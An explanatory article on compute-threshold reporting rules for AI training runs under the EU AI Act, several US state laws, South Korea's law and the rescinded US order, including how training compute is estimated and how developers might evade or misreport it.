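# Responsibility for Evading Compute Reporting in AI Training

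## Training compute, reporting and the parties to a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023 governments have used it to identify models that may need official attention. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and the company that places the model on the market must then notify the European Commission. Such rules depend mostly on the developer, the organisation that decides to train a model and directs the work, to report that it has crossed the threshold. If the developer does not report this, the authorities may not learn that the model exists.

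### What a training run is

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. A training run is one instance of this process, and for the largest models it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the computation usually happens in pre-training, when the model learns from a broad body of data. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, more specific data, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, which also uses compute but is not training.

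Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each typically a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take about 53,000 A100s one week, or 5,300 of them ten weeks. A real run needs more chips or more time, because no job keeps chips at their peak rate throughout. The share of the peak rate that a job achieves is called its utilisation.

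### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators worry about the harm a model could cause and the capabilities that would let it cause harm, but both are hard to measure. There are competing tests of capability, two competent testers can reach different results, and a developer can train a model to do better or worse on a known test. Nobody can fully test a model before it exists, either. Compute is easier to measure, and the developer has a good estimate of it before a large run begins, because it must reserve chips and money in advance. An outside company that operates the chips can check the amount without reading the developer's code or data.

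Compute thresholds are also attractive because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, assuming 2024 rental prices that they call rather optimistic. A threshold at that level does not affect most universities and small firms. Developers also have a reason not to avoid it by training less, because a smaller run with the same design and algorithm produces a weaker model.

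Reporting training compute is useful only if compute is related to capability. Scaling laws describe an observed relationship between the compute used in training and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

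Training compute tracks performance more closely at the frontier than across language models as a whole. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. They divided the differences in score between training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and a remainder specific to each model. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But among models from the ten main developers, after adjusting for developer and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

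A threshold near the frontier therefore uses the relationship where it is strongest. At lower levels of compute, the same measure ranks models poorly. The result is weaker evidence about models that owe much of their ability to stages after pre-training, because the sample ends in March 2025 and the paper calculates compute from parameters and training data with a formula from research on pre-training.

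### The objection, and the first-filter reply

One of critics' two main complaints about the thresholds is that the same number of operations produces more capability every year. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute that the major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models that would once have needed compute well above it.

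The other complaint concerns compute used after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total, although they accepted that later enhancements could raise capability as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute. That advice now looks less safe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes reinforcement-learning compute as an emerging and critical way to improve language models, though in its example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act's preamble uses a broader count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

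Inference is harder to include in a compute threshold. A developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough compute at inference. He does not measure that ratio, but it is undisputed that more inference compute can reduce the training needed, and the thresholds he surveys do not count inference. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objects on more legal grounds that a test based on compute alone departs from the AI Act's original aim of treating technologies neutrally.

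Defenders reply that the threshold was meant only as a first filter. Crossing it should alert the regulator to a model and start closer tests, which should settle what safeguards the model needs. EU law uses a similar device for online platforms, which take on extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act also lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Even Ansari keeps training thresholds as a pre-screen and objects only to treating them as sufficient.

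The reply works better for harmless models above the compute threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no further scrutiny unless the Commission learns of it another way, and the same is true of a model above the threshold that goes unreported. The case for using compute as a filter therefore depends on someone being able to detect unreported training runs.

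### Who takes part, and what each party knows

A developer that needs 16,000 A100 chips for ten weeks might obtain them through an affiliate, a company under the same ownership. The affiliate signs a contract with a reseller, which has bought the capacity from a cloud provider, the company that runs the data centre. The cloud provider's records list the reseller as the customer, the reseller's records list the affiliate, and the developer's name may appear in neither. This arrangement is not suspicious in itself, since corporate groups often buy through subsidiaries and cloud capacity often passes through intermediaries.

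The chips could perform 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at their peak rate. Suppose utilisation is 40%, so the developer's true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 0.95 × 10^25 was used for pre-training and the rest for synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each party knows a different part of this information.

| Party | What it knows at first hand | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
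| Developer | Purpose, model design, data, and the total across all sites | Little that matters for reporting |
| Affiliate | Contract, payments, and who gave it instructions | The technical total |
| Reseller | The affiliate's stated identity and the capacity it resold | Who directs the work, and why |
| Cloud provider | Chips, hours, power draw, and the reseller that pays | Code, data, purpose, and work done on other companies' chips |

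The cloud provider's row is based on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on privacy policies and interviews with six cloud providers. It reports that providers already collect customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer orders and the hours it runs, and data such as power consumption and network traffic. By design, they normally cannot inspect the code or the training data. A customer can falsify much of the information about its identity but can hardly alter the hours for which it is billed, so an investigator who starts from the cloud provider will tend to be more certain of how much compute was used than of who used it.

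The cloud provider in the example can calculate that its chips performed at most 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It cannot tell from the hours alone whether the chips were used to train one model above the EU threshold, to train several below it, or to answer users' requests for much of the time.

When a developer owns its data centres, no outside company bills it for computing or keeps logs, so the regulator depends on what the developer chooses to record and hand over. Heim and colleagues argue that a firm should not escape the duties placed on cloud providers by calling its own use "internal". This would extend the duty to keep records, but the developer under scrutiny would still hold them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also distinguishes renting chips from operating them, on technical grounds. A tenant who rents chips controls its own software but not the underlying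 system or hardware, while an operator has physical control of the hardware, which in theory makes the operator harder to monitor.

### Planning, error, carelessness and evasion

Suppose the ten weeks pass and no report arrives. At least four different sequences of events could explain the missing report, and the cloud provider's invoice could be identical in all of them.

The developer may have deliberately stayed under the threshold, which is lawful avoidance. At 30% utilisation, the same chips and hours yield 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, so the developer has no duty to report under it. A fixed threshold encourages this kind of planning, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts developers' ability to plan a model with the rules in mind among the merits of compute. Better algorithms also fall into this category, since Heim and Koessler treat efficiency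 gains as natural progress rather than circumvention. If lawful planning lets dangerous models through, the remedy is to change the threshold.

Alternatively, the total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer miscounted in good faith, perhaps by including only the 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, as published estimates usually do. This is an error under the AI Act's broader count, but an understandable one, because the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. It can be just as unclear when the duty to notify arises. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also ask for more clarity on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

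Carelessness differs from honest error because the developer never properly tried to calculate the total. For example, the research team might have had the logs and the affiliate the invoices, but nobody was responsible for adding them up. The developer had all the information it needed, and nobody hid anything.

A developer deliberately evades reporting when it knows, or strongly suspects, that it owes a report and acts to keep the authorities from finding out. Knowledge and purpose distinguish this from the other cases, and neither can be inferred from chip-hours. Any proof will be in internal forecasts, messages and the instructions the affiliate received. There are also borderline cases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for their compute, and a developer that adopts the narrowest reading of an unclear rule may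 be mistaken or cynical. Whether it told the regulator which reading it had used is fair but not conclusive evidence of its motive.

Deliberate evasion falls into a few broad categories, which a single scheme can combine:

- Undercounting: the developer records or reports a total below the true one.
- Splitting: the developer spreads one training run over several accounts, clusters or cloud providers so that no single record looks large, a form of what Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, call compute structuring, after the bank customers who break up transactions to avoid automatic reports.
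- Misdescribing a job: the customer presents training as inference or as work unrelated to AI.
- Hiding the customer's identity: an intermediary or a front signs and pays, so that the records name somebody other than the party in control.
- Not disclosing hardware: the owner keeps chips outside registration and monitoring, a possibility that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises for developers who spread their hardware over many sites.

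These methods affect different parts of the evidence. If a developer underreports its compute, the cloud provider's record of hours is still accurate, so comparing the two may expose the undercount. When a developer splits a run across cloud providers, each provider's record can be accurate but show only part of the compute. The legal duty depends on the model's total, which splitting does not change. A false name or job description misstates who used the compute or what for, but the recorded amount is still correct. Undisclosed hardware is the hardest to investigate because there is no outside record to start from.

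## Which laws require large training runs to be reported, and by whom

Failing to report a training run breaks the law only if someone had a duty to report it. Laws that use compute thresholds impose different duties. The EU's AI Act requires the company behind a model to notify a regulator and state how much compute was used to train it. California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which companies to regulate, then require those companies to publish or file other information. South Korea's law is closer to these state laws than to the EU's. None of these laws requires a cloud provider to report a customer's training run, although the US government proposed such a duty in 2024.

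### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two-week limit remains in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act.

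The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model has met the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this means the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The developer in the earlier example would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its calculation. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

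The deadline can pass before training has finished, or even before it has started. The guidelines expect the provider to estimate total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use while it develops the model. If the example developer had planned from the outset to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its two weeks would start with that plan. If it had planned only the 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and later decided to add a long stage of reinforcement learning, the two weeks would start when that decision made it foreseeable that the total would cross the threshold.

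Erben, Negele and colleagues had asked how certain a developer must be before it has to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, a notice may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A developer that forecasts 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP, and whose earlier runs all exceeded their forecasts, could still argue that it expected to stay below the threshold, and the Commission could reply that the developer's own records suggested otherwise.

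The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The duty applies whether or not the company charges for the model and wherever it is based, though a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. In the example, the developer must give notice if it offers the finished model in the EU. The affiliate, the reseller and the cloud provider do not have to give notice merely because they supplied the chips. A company that modifies someone else's model can in some cases become a provider itself.

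To fall under the rule, a model must be general-purpose as well as trained with enough compute. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only forecast the weather is therefore outside the rule, however much compute it took to train.

It is less clear whether a developer must report a general-purpose model that it trains and keeps to itself. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer counts as a provider only when it places a model on the market. Yet the guidelines call for notice before training ends, when the model is not yet on the market. The most natural reading is that the duty applies to a developer that intends to offer the model in the EU. A developer with no such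 plan could fairly argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission, and an investigator might then have to prove that the developer planned to offer the model there, as well as how much compute it used.

A provider that crosses the threshold may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced current models and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument should become easier to make for a model just above 10^25 FLOP as the leading models grow. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Even after the Commission accepts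 them, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to have been misleading.

This procedure makes a developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless a weaker excuse for failing to notify. The Act lets developers argue that their model is harmless, but the process starts with a notification.

If the Commission learns of a model it should have been notified about, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk. The provider's duties then date from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51. If the Commission designates a model on other criteria, such as capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that fails to notify the Commission therefore gains no extra time to evaluate its model, report serious incidents or secure the model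 against theft, and it may also have breached those duties.

The European Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A competitor or researcher could notice that a well-known model is missing, but the list doesn't help anyone detect a model that is unknown outside the company. Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

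### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and the example developer would need about 83 weeks to reach it with the same chips and utilisation.

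A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or started to train one. In California and New York, the definition covers someone who "intends to use" that much compute, so a company can qualify while its run is still far below the threshold. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, so it is less clear whether a company with a half-finished run qualifies there. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

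California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but it does not have to state the training compute.

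Large frontier developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident, such as harm from a loss of control over a model, to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

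New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Its transparency report covers the same points as California's, and it allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

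New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They file it with DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important information changes. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

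The disclosure statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. For a privately held company, the main owners are those with a stake of 5% or more, including those who held one in the past five years. The Act does not list training compute among the required contents, but it does require a company to supply whatever information the office asks for and lets the office consider further reporting rules. New York could therefore ask for a FLOP figure without passing another law.

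**Illinois.** Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law is largely similar to those of California and New York. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same contents for this statement as New York's law. Neither law requires a compute figure, but both let the state agency ask for more information. Companies must renew the statement every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the agency and the state's attorney general.

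From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, which the other two states do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include compute records. But the audit covers the framework and the published reports, not the registration. A company also hires an auditor only after it has accepted that it is a large frontier developer, so one that conceals a large run to avoid that status would not be audited.

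### What evading a report means under each law

In the EU, a developer can evade reporting by failing to notify or by giving a false compute figure. The three states ordinarily don't require a figure, so a developer there evades the law by concealing that it has crossed the threshold and not producing the required registration, safety framework or transparency report.

A company with revenue of $1 billion might do a training run ten times as large as the one in the example. The run would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, of which pre-training would take 0.95 × 10^26. If the company counts only pre-training, it will conclude that it is not a frontier developer and file nothing. No state would have a document with a false number in it. The state would have to reconstruct the company's compute from other evidence to show that it owed a registration.

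National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* recommends that a developer write a memorandum recording its computing assumptions and its affiliates' revenue, to establish whether the law applies. This is sensible advice, and the memorandum would be valuable evidence of whether a mistake was honest. But the RAISE Act does not itself require a company to write one or send it to the state, so the calculation stays in the company's own files.

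All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An understated compute total would break that rule only if it also misled people about the risk. New York and Illinois separately penalise false information in a disclosure statement, so if either state added compute to that statement, a false total would itself be a violation there.

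Developers in these states do not have to disclose some large training runs to anyone. New York's law requires frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to companies with revenue above that amount. The transparency report is due only when a model is deployed, and giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally therefore has nothing to file unless a critical safety incident occurs. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size costs about $70 million, which a start-up with wealthy investors and little revenue could afford.

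Dividing a training run among several companies is less likely to avoid the reporting requirements. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so they could treat companies that jointly train one model as a single developer. California's chapter has no such definition of its own, but like the other two states' laws, it counts affiliates' combined revenue when determining whether a developer is large.

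California may make its threshold easier to check. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether parties other than the developer can verify this. All three laws now lack outside verification. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

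### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop AI and those that build products or services on it. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches the threshold set by decree, which is 10^26 FLOP. Reaching this threshold appears to be necessary but not sufficient, since the decree also includes criteria for how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are.

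An operator that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results of this risk management to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in the American states, the compute total matters mainly because it determines who has to report.

### The rescinded US order and the proposal for cloud providers

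For a little over a year, the US federal government had a more direct reporting rule than any state. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industry. The order required reports from companies developing or intending to develop the most capable general models. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, their security measures, who held the finished models' parameters, and the results of safety tests.

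The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre, equal to about 320,000 A100 chips. At that rate a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Keeping a cluster of that size secret would have been a violation whatever its owner used it for. The EU Act and the three state laws have no equivalent requirement.

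The order also told the Commerce Department to require reports from cloud providers, and the department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US computing capacity would have reported to the cloud provider, which would have forwarded the reports to the government.

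In a chain of contracts like the earlier example, the proposal would have required information to pass from the reseller back to the cloud provider. But it applied only to foreign customers, so a front company registered in the United States might have escaped it. The reporting duty also depended on what the cloud provider knew, and providers normally don't know what is in a customer's code and data.

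The department collected comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the proposal, on 20 January 2025. It appears not to have issued one since. A separate proposal of September 2024, which would have required developers and owners of large clusters to report every quarter, was also unfinished when the order was rescinded. The rescission removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. It left in place a January 2021 order that was the basis for the identity checks, so the department could in principle still complete that part of the rule.

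No federal statute or regulation appears to have replaced the rescinded duties, and American developers' compute-based obligations now come from state laws. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting safety incidents in place of their own, and Illinois may do so if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### Which party each law binds

Under current laws, a cloud provider or a customer must report only if it is also the model's developer, or "provider" in EU terms. Google, for instance, rents out chips and also trains models, but it would have to report only on its own models.

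| Law and status | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer | Where nobody has to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Notifies the Commission above 10^25 FLOP, with a compute figure | No duty | No duty | Models below the threshold, unless designated; arguably models never meant for the EU market |
| California SB 53, in force | Publishes a transparency report on deployment above 10^26 operations and reports critical incidents; large developers also publish a framework and report on internal risks; no compute figure | No duty | No duty | Undeployed models of smaller developers, unless a critical incident occurs |
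| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, and large developers must register; no compute figure listed | No duty | No duty | As in California; also models with no link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315, first duties from 1 January 2027 | Similar to New York, with annual audits of large developers from 2028; no compute figure listed | No duty | No duty | As in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force | Submits the results of its risk management if it meets the decree's conditions, including 10^26 FLOP | No duty | No duty | Systems that do not meet the decree's conditions |
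| US Executive Order 14110, rescinded January 2025 | Reported current and planned training above 10^26 operations | Reported only as the owner of a very large cluster | No duty | All runs, since the rescission |
| US proposal of January 2024, not made final | No duty | Would have reported foreign customers' large training runs | Foreign customers would have had to prove their identity | Would have left out US customers' runs |

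## How the compute of a training run is counted

Good-faith estimates of the same model's training compute can differ widely. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the total, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips used to train it. A provider may use either, or another method, as long as its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

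### Estimating from the model's design

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network, and a transformer is dense if it uses every parameter on every token. For large dense transformers, the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

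6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer trains on the same data repeatedly, every repetition counts. One model in the annex used 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. An estimate based only on the size of that dataset would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

The formula leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and to a small extent on much longer ones. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation.

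A larger error is possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. Training a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. Using all 600 billion in the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times the correct figure.

### Estimating from the chips

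The second method needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the average utilisation. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. In one day (86,400 seconds), a cluster of 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs:

16,000 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

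It would finish the 70-billion-parameter model in about 11.5 days, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 183 days. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Utilisation is harder for an outsider to establish than the number of chips or the length of the run. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models. Within that range, the same cluster could take from 12 to 37 days to reach the EU threshold.

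Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A gap of that size can put one estimate above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the other below it, for instance 1.2 × 10^25 based on the chips and 0.86 × 10^25 based on the model's design. They proposed that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which here is just above 10^25. The Commission instead left the choice of method to the provider, so a developer with two such estimates has an incentive to choose the lower one.

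The 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a report of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 0.84 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25. The developer in the earlier example counted only its 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, and its true total of 1.2 × 10^25 is within 30% of that figure. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, particularly before training ends, so it would be a poor excuse for a developer that knew it had left out whole stages of training.

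### What goes into the total

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates its parameters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major AI developers, recommends its own rules in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The two sets of rules agree on several points, but the Forum's do not address some of the activities that now matter most.

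| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces | Counts, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not addressed |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but parameter updates count; training a separate model to score answers does not | Not addressed |
| Discarded branches, meaning versions that the developer abandons | Do not count if they helped only through lessons that people learnt | Do not count |
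| Recomputation, meaning repeated calculations that save memory | Does not count | Does not count |
| Distillation, meaning training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" | Training the student counts; training the teacher does not | Not addressed |
| Merged models | Training the combined parameters counts | All components count if the developer trains the combination further |
| Number format | Every operation counts equally | Every operation counts equally |

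**Synthetic data.** Generating data can take a model over the threshold. It requires only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens with a dense model of 400 billion parameters, and includes the best of them in its 15 trillion training tokens. This adds 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25.

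The compute used to generate training data counts in full even if the developer keeps only some of the data. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts because the provider needed them to find the ten. If the experiment fails and the provider discards all the results, none of the compute counts. A developer's records therefore have to show whether any of the generated data was used to train the model.

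Public data are exempt because a provider may be unable to tell whether a model wrote them. As worded, the exemption also seems to cover data that a provider generates and then publishes itself. Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude all reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors would struggle to work out which model had produced them, but the AI Act's preamble counts such data. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates the amount for the model phi-4 at about 25% of its pre-training compute, though it describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

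In reinforcement learning, the model's practice attempts at a task use compute, which should count under the general rule because the attempts contribute to capability. They can also use far more compute than the updates that follow. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

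Many developers also train a reward model, which scores the attempts. The Commission excludes the compute for training it but does not mention the compute for running it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for running it when the scores depend on the model being trained and nobody could reuse them for another model.

Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps with their own estimates. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, more than five times the share given in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

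**Distillation.** A student model can gain much of its teacher's ability with little training compute. According to Epoch AI, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission's count for the student includes that 3% but not the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to generate the teacher's examples for the student probably counts under the general rule, although the annex does not mention it.

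A developer could therefore sell a student model below the threshold whose ability came from a teacher model above it. The developer's duty to notify the Commission about the teacher may depend on whether the teacher is placed on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for a process essential to a product for others. A teacher might meet that test, since the student could not exist without it.

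Some developers merge models by combining the parameters of several into one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP, trains two copies of it on different data with another 0.2 × 10^25 each, and averages their parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting each piece of work once, which gives 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the full totals of the two finished models counts the base twice and gives 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission does not explicitly say which is right, but double counting would be hard to defend as a measure of compute.

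Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component when a mixture-of-experts model is built from existing models. A model built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, while adding their compute gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's wording better supports adding the compute of all the components.

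During the backward pass, a chip needs intermediate results from the forward pass. To save memory, it can discard them and calculate them again. If it recalculates everything, it performs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more work for the same model. The design formula does not count the repeated operations. An estimate based on the chips used excludes them only if the developer derives utilisation from the tokens processed, since a measure of how busy the chips were includes the repeated work.

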